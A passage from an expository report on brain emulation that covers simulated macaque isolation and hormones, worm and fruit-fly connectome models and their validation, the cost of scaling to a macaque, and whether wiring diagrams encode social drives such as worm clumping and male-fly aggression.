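where r is the amount the glands release in each time step and k is the fraction of the hormone that the body clears away. The release depends on signals from the brain, which change when the animal wins, loses or takes fright. The hormone then acts on the brain, so h is one of the inputs I in Sandberg and Bostrom's rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). If the builders fixed h at its level on the day of the scan, a male copied just after a victory would keep a winner's hormones however many fights he lost.

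A hormone's level depends as much on how fast the body clears it as on how fast the body releases it. With steady release, the level h settles at r/k, the release rate divided by the clearance rate constant. A simulated body that cleared cortisol at half the proper rate would therefore double the level, unless the brain responded by cutting release. The copy could then be permanently stressed even if its brain was emulated accurately.

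Neurons in the hypothalamus produce oxytocin, so an accurate emulation of the brain would include its source. Those neurons would still need the right signals from the body, including those from gentle touch.

A raised copy would also need the right hormones at the right ages. Testosterone before birth probably explains the isolated males' rough play, since female rhesus monkeys exposed to extra testosterone in the womb also play more roughly. An adult copy's brain has already been through that stage and through puberty.

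### One macaque, run alone

Suppose someone copies the brain of our macaque, who ranks in the middle of her group, and runs it in a bare simulated room. The copy has food, light and a simple body, but no companions, smells or sense of touch. Nobody has done this, so the claims here about the copy are inferences, some of them supported by experiments on living adults.

Her wish for company should persist, and at first it should probably grow. Hennessy, McCowan and colleagues (2014), in *Depressive-like behavioral response of adult male rhesus monkeys during routine animal husbandry*, watched 26 males that had moved from outdoor groups to single indoor cages. In the first week, 18 sat hunched, and 21 showed at least one sign that resembled depression. This later evidence suggests that isolation does affect adult monkeys, although McGill University's *History Module* states that isolating older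 monkeys for as long as Harlow isolated infants had practically no effect on their behaviour.

The move indoors could have caused this by itself. *Recognising depression in non-human primates*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment that controlled for the move by taking 12 macaques indoors alone and 12 with a companion they liked. The two groups hunched for similar lengths of time during the first eight days. After two weeks back in their old group and a second move indoors, the solitary monkeys hunched more and were less active. None showed enough signs for long enough to meet the review's criteria for depression. If these monkeys could still smell and hear others, the copy would be worse off than they were. She would also lack the feel of her own fur.

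The copy's attachment to her sister and her wariness of the higher-ranking female should also last for some time, because both depend on memories in the copied brain. They may eventually weaken, since nothing in the room would refresh them. None of these experiments shows how fast. Showing her the sister on a screen might not help, since McKinney and colleagues report that infant monkeys separated from their mothers seemed more upset when their mothers were still in view.

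Her dominance drive should persist too, even with nobody to compete against, but her place in the hierarchy would not. De Waal explains that a young female learns whom she can beat by finding out in which fights her mother and sisters will help her. According to *Shedding light on social dominance within the affective neuroscience personality scales*, eight months with their mothers was enough for laboratory infants to learn their ranks, which typically stay stable after separation. But experiments that changed which relatives were present showed that dominant females can't hold their positions when they have less family support. If the copy later joined a group of strangers, she would probably expect a mid-ranking female's share of the food and lose that expectation after a few fights. A copied male would have a different problem, because male rhesus monkeys usually enter a new group at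 the bottom and rise the longer they stay, as *The rhesus macaque as a success story of the Anthropocene* describes.

The copy probably wouldn't develop the full syndrome of Harlow's isolates, because she had a normal infancy. McKinney and colleagues found that three-year-old monkeys confined in steel chambers for up to 80 days became passive and clung to each other afterwards. Infants that had spent six weeks in the chambers instead clasped themselves and showed almost no interest in others. A lonely adult copy might therefore cling to the first companion she met. A raised copy that spent its infancy in the same bare room would be much closer to Harlow's isolates. Its builders could cause this damage by accident, because a copy running at a thousand times normal speed would live through six months in less than four and a half hours.

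Builders could also wrongly conclude that the emulation had lost the macaque's social motives. In *Social housing status impacts rhesus monkeys’ affective responding*, adult monkeys that lived alone took food from beside frightening objects faster than monkeys with companions did, and mostly reacted less to threats. After some weeks alone, our macaque's copy might likewise seem bold, inactive and uninterested in others because the emulation was accurately reproducing a monkey that had been alone too long. Restarting her from the original scan would undo these changes, but each restart would return her to the first day of separation.

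The original brain and the conditions in which it runs therefore contribute different things. A copy raised from infancy starts with dispositions, such as those to cling, play, compete and form attachments. Two copies of the same infant rhesus macaque, one raised among other rhesus macaques and one among stumptails, would probably differ in how often they made peace. A copy of an adult has the same dispositions but also the effects of that animal's life, including any early harm. Even a perfect emulation of an adult that Harlow had raised in isolation would probably attack infants, while a copy grown from the same animal's genes and raised in good company probably would not.

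## How worm and fly nervous systems are simulated, and how well

Nobody can yet run a macaque's brain on a computer, but researchers have built working models of the nervous systems of a roundworm and a fruit fly. Although neither animal has anything like a macaque's social life, the models test a step that every kind of brain copy requires, which is going from a dead brain to a program that behaves as the living brain did.

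### From a preserved brain to a running model

Mapping a brain synapse by synapse destroys it. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, stain it with heavy metals, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and image each section with an electron microscope. Any recordings of brain activity must therefore come first, while the animal is alive. Zanichelli and colleagues found that datasets that cover both activity and wiring in the same individual are extremely rare.

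Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. Correcting the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain took 33 person-years, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), a blog post on fly simulations. The result is a table whose entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i.

The table doesn't show whether a neuron excites or inhibits the ones it contacts. Modellers infer this from the neurotransmitter the neuron releases, which software predicts from the appearance of its synapses. A wrong guess can reverse a result. About 24% of the fly's neurons release glutamate, which can have either effect. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) normally treated glutamate as inhibitory. When they treated it as excitatory,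 bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in their model.

Modellers must also choose how much detail to give each neuron. The simplest model is a point neuron, which has no shape and fires when its combined input passes a threshold. More realistic models divide the neuron into compartments or track the ion channels in its membrane, but they need more measurements, and the images supply few of them. Even a point neuron needs a threshold, a signal delay and a strength for each synapse.

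Modellers mainly fill these gaps by borrowing values from experiments on other animals, adjusting the values until the model reproduces recordings, or training the model to do a task that the real circuit does. Borrowed averages can mislead, because the average of several working neurons' settings may describe a neuron that doesn't work. If modellers instead trained a macaque model by rewarding it for staying near companions, the model's sociability would not be evidence that the scan had preserved the animal's own.

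The last steps are to connect the model to a body and test it. Simulated eyes, skin or taste organs send signals to the sensory neurons, and the motor neurons control the body's movement. Researchers can then test the model against recordings they didn't use to build it, the effects of silencing or stimulating particular neurons, and the animal's behaviour.

### One neuron in numbers

Shiu and colleagues used a common point-neuron model called leaky integrate-and-fire. The neuron adds up its inputs, its voltage leaks back towards a resting level, and it fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. Two equations describe this:

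dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the input still acting on it. The voltage responds over a time T of 20 milliseconds (ms), and the input fades over a time τ of 5 ms. Each time an excitatory upstream neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 mV for every synapse it makes onto this neuron. When an inhibitory one fires, g falls by the same amount per synapse. If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, returns to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 ms.

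Suppose a resting neuron receives one signal through 100 excitatory synapses. Its input g jumps to 27.5 mV, and t milliseconds later its voltage has risen by

v − V_rest = (27.5 / 3)(e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5)),

where the 3 comes from (T − τ)/τ. The rise peaks after about 9 ms at 4.3 mV. The neuron gets as far as −47.7 mV and doesn't fire. If a second identical signal arrives 10 ms after the first, it adds to what is left of the first, and the neuron fires about 3 ms later. To fire the neuron with a single signal, the connection would need at least 162 synapses.

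Whether a neuron fires depends on its threshold as well as its wiring. Without a threshold, the two signals together would bring the voltage to a peak of about −44.2 mV. If the real neuron's threshold were −44 mV instead of −45 mV, it would not fire, even though its connections would look the same under a microscope.

### Why 302 neurons took so long

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published their wiring in 1986. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) described an international project to build a digital worm from the physiology up, with simulated neurons and a soft body in fluid. By 2018 the project had connected its body model to its software for simulating networks of neurons, as described in a later overview also titled *OpenWorm*, but it was still some way from producing a convincing worm.

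The worm has so few neurons that its wiring is easy to list, but the wiring doesn't show how each neuron responds. Most worm neurons signal through gradual changes in voltage rather than all-or-nothing spikes, so the equations above don't suit them well. They also influence each other through chemicals that travel outside the synapses, and the connectome doesn't include this signaling. Researchers have so far recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

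*Dynamic Worm* (Kim and Shlizerman, 2018) describes an earlier whole-worm model that connected a simulated nervous system to muscles and fed the body's movements back to it. The simulated worm crawled forwards and backwards and turned, but only when the researchers stimulated precise combinations of sensory neurons and interneurons, the neurons that connect other neurons. A living worm crawls without anyone choosing which neurons to stimulate, so the model could produce the movements but lacked whatever normally starts them.

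BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024, came closer. It combined realistically shaped neurons, fitted to recordings from live worms, with a soft body in a three-dimensional environment. The brain moved the body, the movement changed what the worm sensed, and the worm zigzagged towards food much as real worms do. Heading for food is the simplest kind of pursuit, and simulating it this well took 38 years from the publication of the worm's wiring diagram. *From small brains to smart machines*, a 2026 review, describes a similar model that also reproduces the arrangement of muscle fibres and how contractions move the body.

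### What the fly model got right

The fly has about 140,000 neurons, and its connectome is much more recent, yet the simplest kind of simulation worked surprisingly well. Shiu and colleagues modelled 127,400 neurons and gave them all the same electrical properties. They took every value from earlier work except the strength of a single synapse (the 0.275 mV in the example), which they set so that a strong sugar signal made the motor neuron MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

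Shiu and colleagues tuned the model on MN9's response to sugar, so that response is a weak test of the model. A better test is whether the response depends on the fly's actual wiring. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the correct connection strengths, but in only one of 100 with the strengths shuffled at random.

They then tested the model's predictions on living flies. In one experiment they used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was right about 101 types, or 95%. But only 14 of the 106 types lifted the proboscis, so someone who guessed "no effect" every time would have been right 87% of the time.

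Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiments. Excluding the light-activation experiment lowers this to 84%, which is a fairer measure of how well the model predicts. Raising or lowering the strength of a synapse by 30%, with the sensory input adjusted to compensate, reduced overall accuracy only to 85–88%.

Some of the correct predictions were unexpected. Researchers had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low levels of salt. The model correctly predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of touch neurons contact the same grooming neuron, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. Judging by these counts alone, both should activate it. The model predicted that only the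 first group would do so strongly, and recordings confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancelled the second group's effect.

The model missed the effect of a neuron type called Phantom, which makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting a neuron that suppresses feeding. All the model's neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent one changes nothing. The model also failed on Usnea, a neuron type that probably works by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. It also treats neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as ordinary excitatory ones.

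These omissions matter more in a model of motivation than in a model of a reflex. A real fly extends its proboscis to sugar when it is hungry, and hunger acts mainly by adjusting its sugar-sensing neurons. The simulated fly has no hunger, so it responds to every drop of sugar in the same way. Shiu and colleagues reproduced the pathway from taste to movement, but not the changing internal state that makes an animal want food at some times and ignore it at others. A model of our macaque built this way might make grooming movements when it saw her sister, but it would be no keener to groom after three days alone.

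### Many settings for one wiring diagram

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) filled in the unknown values by training a model of 45,669 neurons, of 64 types, in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers. They then showed the model video clips and adjusted these numbers, using the methods for training artificial neural networks, until the model could estimate how things in the clips were moving.

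They trained the models without any recordings of neural activity, so they could use recordings from 26 earlier studies as a test. Some visual neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Researchers had measured this preference in 32 of the cell types, and the ten best models, taken together, predicted all 32 correctly. They also correctly identified the best-known neurons that respond to motion in a particular direction. With the real wiring but random settings, the model still predicted the preferences for brighter or dimmer light but was poor at predicting responses to the direction of motion.

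Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models from the same wiring diagram. In real flies, T4c neurons respond to upward motion. They did so in some of the models, but in others they responded to downward motion, and in a third group they had no preferred direction. The three groups performed the task almost equally well, with average errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. A researcher who checked only performance could easily have picked a model in which T4c neurons responded to downward motion.

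*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studies this general problem with pairs of artificial networks. One network, the teacher, stands for the brain. The other, the student, gets the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, and learns to do the same task. According to a summary on World Wide, a site that lists scientific talks, the wiring is often not enough to make the student's activity match the teacher's. In those cases, the student does the same task through different internal activity, so it simulates the teacher but does not emulate it in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

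Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also found that recordings from a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity, and their theory indicates which neurons are most useful to record. The fly models are consistent with this. Experiments show that T4c neurons prefer upward motion. If a researcher discards every model in which they don't, the remaining models are also right about two types of neuron that supply input to T4c.

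Sparse wiring also makes a network's activity easier to predict from its connectome. When Lappalainen and colleagues predicted the activity of simulated networks from wiring alone, the correlation between real and predicted activity was 0.85 for networks in which each neuron had 10% of the possible connections, and 0.38 for networks with 80%. With estimates of the strength of each connection, it was above 0.9 for both. Real brains are sparsely connected, so a macaque's connectome might considerably narrow the possibilities for its neural activity. But the method also needs a task to train the network on. Biologists could name the task of the fly's motion detectors in advance, but nobody can yet do this for a macaque's hypothalamus.

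### A fly with a body

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected a complete emulation of a fruit fly's brain to a virtual body, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported. In the company's video, a fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean off simulated dust, walks on and eats. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* said the underlying brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. Shiu and colleagues built that model. Their overall figure was 91%, and the 95% matches the result of their light-activation experiment.

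Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It describes combining existing parts: Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's vision model, and a published fly body with 87 joints in a physics simulator. Every 15 ms, the program passes signals from the body to the brain and back. Contact with virtual sugar activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates the touch neurons that trigger grooming.

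The simulated brain has little control over how the body moves. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body. Eon's program reads only a handful of these, along with the motor neurons of the proboscis. Two types of descending neuron control steering and another controls forward speed. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn these few signals into leg movements. The team set by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. Eon calls the visual signals "decorative" because they have almost no effect on what the simulated fly does.

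Several neuroscientists objected to the word "upload" because researchers have not yet measured how most of the fly's neurons behave electrically. Mineault says "we have not uploaded flies", referring to the virtual flies that circulated online in 2026. Philip Shiu's model also falls short of a standard he helped to write. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, requires even a minimal emulation to represent the diversity of cell types, but the model gives every neuron the same electrical properties. Shiu is a member of Eon's team and owns shares in the company.

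Eon's fly is still a useful demonstration that a connectome can respond to a body in a continuous loop, but it is weak evidence that a copy inherits motives. The company acknowledges that the simulation largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning, and that these change how a real fly responds to the same taste. Nothing in the program would make the fly stop seeking food after a meal, though a viewer who sees it stop grooming to eat may suppose that it wants the food.

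A model that researchers showed at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2026 connects the nervous system to the body in much more detail. It uses a map of the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to the spinal cord. According to 许 (2026), a Chinese news report titled *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, the team, which includes Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus, linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to their sensory neurons. The first connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which also contains the circuits for courtship, had appeared two months before the meeting.

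When the team prompted this fly to walk left or right, a group of its descending neurons became active in a pattern like the one in live flies making similar movements. Activating the same neurons while the fly walked forwards made it turn. Helen Yang, a neuroscientist who had worked on the fly connectome but not on this model, called the approach very promising. The match in the descending neurons is better evidence of a faithful copy than the walking is, because a program can learn to walk without any fly neurons. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes an earlier virtual fly that walked and flew realistically, controlled by an ordinary artificial network trained on the movements of real flies.

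### The digital sphinx

Bingni Brunton and colleagues made this point more forcefully in eLife in August 2026. They used the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* to control a simulated fly's body. Worms have no legs, and their nervous systems did not evolve to coordinate six of them. But with a trained interface between the worm's network and the fly's body, the simulated fly walked. They called the result a "digital sphinx", after the mythical creature with a human head and a lion's body.

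A little algebra shows how this is possible. Suppose an interface calculates the angle of one leg joint at time t as a weighted sum of the activity of n neurons:

y(t) = w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + … + wₙxₙ(t).

Here x₁(t) is the activity of the first neuron at time t, and training sets the weights w. Matching a movement at n moments gives n equations, and n neurons provide n weights to adjust. If the neurons' activity patterns are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), then for any movement, some set of weights matches it exactly at those moments. With 302 neurons and a time step of 10 ms, that covers three seconds, many times longer than a fly's step. A body that slips and has to recover is harder to control and needs more training, but the network in the middle still only has to supply varied activity, which the interface can learn to convert into movement.

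The sphinx shows that if training has shaped the connection between brain and body, we can't judge from lifelike walking whether the wiring is right. The wiring may still matter to how a fly walks. Many of the amateur demonstrations that followed the release of the male connectome have the same limitation. According to Mineault, the program in which a fly's connectome appears to play the video game Beat Saber had learned a single music track, hardly used what the fly saw, and didn't work on other tracks.

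Researchers can check for this problem by scrambling the wiring, training a new interface and seeing whether the behaviour comes back. If it does, the original wiring wasn't responsible for it. They can also freeze the interface and test the model in situations it wasn't trained on, or silence particular neurons and compare the effect with that in a living animal. Shiu and colleagues' results are stronger than their model's simplicity suggests because they didn't train an interface. In the model, they stimulated identified sensory neurons, read the activity of identified motor neurons, and correctly predicted how activating or silencing the neurons in between would affect real flies.

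A macaque copy would be especially easy to misjudge in this way. Controllers trained on films of macaques would already contain the movements of grooming, huddling and threatening, so a simulated monkey might part its neighbour's fur convincingly even if its brain were a worm's connectome. A preference that the trainers could not have put in would be better evidence of inheritance. If the films showed only other monkeys, and the copy still went to our macaque's sister and avoided the one female she feared, those choices would have to come from the scan.

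### From a fly to a macaque

The table combines figures from the two editions of Zanichelli and colleagues' report. The report doesn't cover macaques, but its figures for other animals give a sense of how far off emulating a macaque brain is.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All, in about ten datasets | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% |
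| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All, in both sexes | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre | Small patches, in patients |

Reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 each, reconstructing a mouse's neurons would cost $7 billion. Live Science's comparison with the Darwin Monkey computer implies that a macaque has about 2 billion neurons, which would cost $200 billion. A widely used count of about 6 billion would raise that to $600 billion. Mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish's, but tracing software is improving fast, and the latest methods make far fewer errors.

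Imaging is slow too. The largest piece of mammalian brain mapped in full detail is about one cubic millimetre, and current projects aim for ten. A macaque's brain is roughly 90,000 cubic millimetres. At one cubic millimetre a month each, a thousand microscopes would need seven and a half years to image it. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, each cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ image points, so the whole brain would produce about 90 exabytes of data at one byte per point (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The best compression methods could reduce that by a factor of up to 128. Faster light microscopes have already imaged whole mouse brains in chemically expanded tissue, but not yet finely enough to trace every connection.

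Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At that rate, 6 billion neurons would need 90 to 180 terabytes, which would fit on a few hundred of the largest graphics processors of 2025. Moving signals between so many processors quickly enough would be harder than storing the model.

The most serious gap is in recordings of living brains. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect doing so in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They recommend learning from worms, fish and flies how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then applying those rules to mammals. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle that contributed to their report, said scientists expected full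 emulations of the zebrafish and fly in three to eight years and of a human in a few decades. A macaque would presumably fall in between.

The gap is also wider for the hypothalamus and brainstem, which matter for motives and lie deep beneath the cortex. The best methods for recording many neurons at once use light, which doesn't reach far into tissue, so most large recordings in mammals come from the cortex, near the surface. The builders of an early macaque emulation might therefore check its cortex against thousands of hours of recordings but have to infer most of the settings for its hypothalamus from other species.

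## Whether a wiring diagram contains social drives

The simulated worms and flies described so far crawl, feed, groom and walk, always alone. Living roundworms also gather in clumps, and living flies court and fight. The roundworm and the fly are the only adult animals with complete wiring diagrams, so only they allow a direct test of how much a biologist could learn about a social tendency from the wiring. The worm's diagram reveals very little about its best-studied social tendency. The fly's diagram reveals much more, but it doesn't explain why a male can still be more ready to fight ten minutes after the event that aroused him.

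### One amino acid

Some strains of *C. elegans* feed alone, spread out over a lawn of bacteria. Others crowd where the food is thickest, in clumps that can contain hundreds of worms. In 1998 Mario de Bono and Cornelia Bargmann traced the difference to the receptor gene *npr-1*, as the review *Select Neuropeptides and their G-Protein Coupled Receptors* describes. The receptor, NPR-1, resembles a vertebrate receptor for the signalling molecule neuropeptide Y. At position 215 of the protein, solitary worms have the amino acid valine and social worms have phenylalanine. Worms that inherit one copy of each version feed alone.

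The receptor suppresses clumping. When researchers disabled it in N2, the solitary strain most laboratories use, the worms began to clump, according to *The FMRFamide-Like Peptide Family in Nematodes*. The phenylalanine version still suppresses clumping, but more weakly. Social worms that produced extra FLP-21, a neuropeptide that activates the receptor, stopped feeding in clumps, and social worms without FLP-21 clumped even more. N2 is also unusually solitary. *Variation in Social Feeding Behaviors and Interactions Among Caenorhabditis Nematodes* notes that wild strains from a range of environments feed more socially than N2 does.

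Clumping may not be very social. Some biologists think worms clump because the 21% oxygen in ordinary air stresses them and clumps contain less, much as a monkey might huddle only for warmth. *Regulation of hyperoxia-induced social behaviour in Pristionchus pacificus nematodes* warns that the labels "social" and "solitary" oversimplify. But at least part of the difference between the strains concerns other worms, because the strains also respond differently to chemicals those worms give off. Jang, Kim and colleagues tested one such pheromone in *Neuromodulatory State and Sex Specify Alternative Behaviors through Antagonistic Synaptic Pathways*. It repelled ordinary hermaphrodites (the common sex, which produces both eggs and sperm), attracted males, and usually had no effect on hermaphrodites with reduced *npr-1* activity.

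### The RMG neurons

In 2009 Bargmann's laboratory found where in the nervous system the receptor has this effect. Rockefeller University's *Research defines neurons that control sociability in worms* describes one pair of neurons, called RMG, at the hub of a small network. Sensory neurons that detect oxygen, food and pheromones connect to RMG, mostly through gap junctions, which are channels that carry electrical signals directly between cells. When the researchers killed RMG with a laser in a social strain, the worms no longer gathered.

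In Macosko's account, an active RMG amplifies signals from ASK, a type of neuron that senses pheromones, and the worm approaches its neighbours. The valine version of NPR-1 inhibits RMG, and the worm ignores or avoids its neighbours. *Multimodal sensory processing in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that worms with a highly active RMG also approach pheromones at concentrations that repel solitary worms.

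Someone with only the wiring diagram could have guessed that RMG was important, because it sends chemical synapses to more neurons than any other cell in the worm, according to *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome*. But the diagram doesn't show how active RMG is, and in Macosko's account that activity determines whether the worm is social. The electron microscope images that show synapses don't show the amino acids in a receptor. A map of the neurons that make NPR-1 wouldn't help either, because worms of both strains make it. A biologist would need the gene's sequence or a measurement of how strongly the receptor works. The two versions of the receptor might also cause small differences in wiring as a worm grows, but Macosko's account doesn't require them.

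The anatomy was also misleading about the route the signals take. Researchers had inferred from the anatomy and from genetic experiments that the gap junctions were important, but they didn't know whether signals could pass through RMG or in which direction. In 2015, *Decoding a neural circuit controlling global animal state in C. elegans* reported that worms still changed their activity in response to oxygen after researchers killed or silenced ASK, which was a main output of the hub in the earlier account.

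A builder who copied a worm from its wiring alone would thus have to guess the setting of RMG. Either guess would match the diagram, but one would give the copy the wrong response to other worms. Adding vasopressin receptors made male meadow voles prefer their partners, which suggests that mammals' social behavior can also differ in ways a wiring diagram doesn't show.

### Measuring what the wiring predicts

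*npr-1* is one gene and might be an unusual case. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how wiring relates to activity across the worm's whole head. They engineered worms in which a pulse of light could activate one neuron at a time, and recorded how the others responded over the next 30 seconds. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons in 113 worms, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

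Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to influence each other than neurons several steps apart, but many directly connected pairs showed no detectable influence. Because signals also travel by indirect routes, Randi and colleagues built a simulation from the connectome that included every route, and compared its predictions with their measurements. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the simulation scored below 0 across all pairs. They then adjusted the strength and sign of each connection to fit the data as well as possible, without adding connections missing from the diagram, and the fit improved but was still poor.

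Some of the missing influence travels outside the synapses, through neuropeptides and other chemicals. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release many of these chemicals. The simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to RID, a neuron with few, weak outgoing connections. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only by this route. Some of these signals took effect in less than a second, so they aren't just a slow background influence.

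These chemicals explain only part of the mismatch, because the simulation agreed better with the mutants than with normal worms, but still poorly. The simulation's assumptions about timing may also be wrong, and the same pair of neurons often responded differently from one trial to the next. The recorded worms were also not quite normal, since they crawled at about 0.02 millimetres a second when free, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, and the researchers held them still for the recordings. Randi and colleagues add that drifting peptides may suit an animal a millimetre long, and that in a larger brain they might act more slowly, more weakly or over a smaller part of it.

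Researchers can map this second kind of connection. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023) presents a draft diagram of the worm's "wireless" signalling, based on data on which neurons make which peptides and receptors and tests of which peptides activate which receptors. The diagram would show where NPR-1 is and which peptides reach it, but a builder would still need to know which version of the receptor the worm had.

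### The male fly's connectome

Male and female fruit flies have mostly the same neurons but behave very differently towards other flies, so comparing their brains is a good way to look for social motives in wiring. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) presents the first map of a male's brain and nerve cord and compares his brain with a female's. The map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, according to the published abstract.

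| Types of neuron | Number |
|---|---|
| Same form in both sexes | 8,069 |
| In both sexes, with a different form | 138 |
| Only in the male | 289 |
| Only in the female | 71 |

Just under 5% of the neurons in the male fly's brain belong to types that differ between the sexes. But these neurons connect widely, and 12% of the male's neurons show some difference in wiring, compared with 4% of the female's, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an account by one of the laboratories that led the work. The team's 2025 preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, had put these figures at 18% and 8%. Such figures are hard to estimate precisely with so few brains. When the team's software compared connections between types that look the same in both sexes, it marked 11% of them as different, but on inspection most of these apparent differences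 came from tracing errors or inconsistent definitions of cell types.

Sensory and motor neurons are nearly identical in males and females. The differences are concentrated in the neurons between them, where the brain combines information and selects an action. For example, a courting male sings by vibrating one wing. Neurons called vpoEN respond to the song in both sexes and have the same shape in both. In females, they excite other neurons that open the reproductive tract for mating. Males lack those other neurons, and their vpoEN neurons connect instead to a type of P1 neuron, part of a male-only group that promotes courtship and aggression.

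Smell works similarly. Males produce a pheromone called cVA, which makes females more receptive and males more aggressive. In the male, Berg and colleagues found a pathway from the neurons that detect cVA to an inhibitory connection directly onto the song circuit. This pathway may help stop males from courting each other.

Even a clear difference in how sensory information is routed doesn't always reflect a difference in motivation. *A sex-specific switch between visual and olfactory inputs underlies adaptive sex differences* (Nojima, Rings and colleagues, 2021) describes a cluster of two neurons on each side of the brain. In males, the cluster receives visual information and helps them follow a female. In females, it receives mainly information about smells and helps them choose a place to lay eggs alongside others. When the researchers silenced the cluster in males, the males began courting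 as promptly as usual but lost track of the female, often singing when she wasn't in front of them. Nojima and colleagues conclude that the males had trouble locating her, not less desire to court. An emulation of a male with a fault in this cluster would still be motivated to court but would have trouble following the female.

In the same experiments, Nojima and colleagues activated the visual neurons that feed the male cluster, but the cluster responded only after they applied drugs that block inhibition. They suspect that in a living male the connection opens when he is aroused. A connectome contains the connection whether it is open or closed.

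### P1 neurons and a state that lasts

P1 neurons respond to the smell and sight of other flies, and they stand out in the wiring diagram. Berg and colleagues sorted the cell types of the male's central brain into 305 clusters by their connections. Only 13 clusters were unusually rich in types that differ between the sexes, and the richest contained many kinds of P1 neuron. Each of the other 12 connects to it through at least 1,000 synapses. Someone with both sexes' wiring diagrams could therefore have identified this cluster as a centre of male behaviour without ever having watched a fly.

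P1's function was harder to guess. It promotes aggression between males as well as courtship, but biologists who had watched flies for years thought it served only courtship. In *P1 interneurons promote a persistent internal state that enhances inter-male aggression*, Hoopfer, Jung and colleagues (2015) tested about 3,000 lines of flies, using warmth to activate a different set of neurons in each. Males fought more in about 20 lines. In three of these they also courted other males, and the sets of neurons activated in those three lines shared almost nothing except 8 to 10 P1 neurons on each side of the brain.

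Hoopfer and colleagues then controlled these neurons with flashes of light. Up to 20 flashes a second made males fight more but hardly sing. At 30 or more, they sang while the light was on and fought once it went off. Males also fought less if their opponent lacked the pheromones that identify a male.

In the most revealing experiment, the researchers separated two male flies with an opaque barrier and used light to activate their P1 neurons for one minute. The males sang for a few minutes. The researchers removed the barrier ten minutes after the light went off, when the males' singing and movement had been back to normal for at least five minutes. The males then fought much more than males whose P1 neurons had not been activated. Because they had not met in the meantime, the cause must have been a state inside each fly that had no visible effect until a rival appeared.

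This is the closest thing to a social motive that anyone has switched on in a fly. Hoopfer and colleagues speculate that it normally serves as a memory of a female. In their account, contact with her activates P1 neurons, which makes the male readier to fight a rival he meets some minutes later. P1 neurons can produce aggression, but attempts to reduce natural fighting by silencing or killing them failed, so nobody knows how often they produce it in ordinary life.

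### What a spiking model would leave out

Shiu and colleagues' model of the fly brain would not reproduce this state, because they built it from a female's connectome, which has no P1 neurons. The same kind of model built from a male's connectome would include these neurons but might still not reproduce the state.

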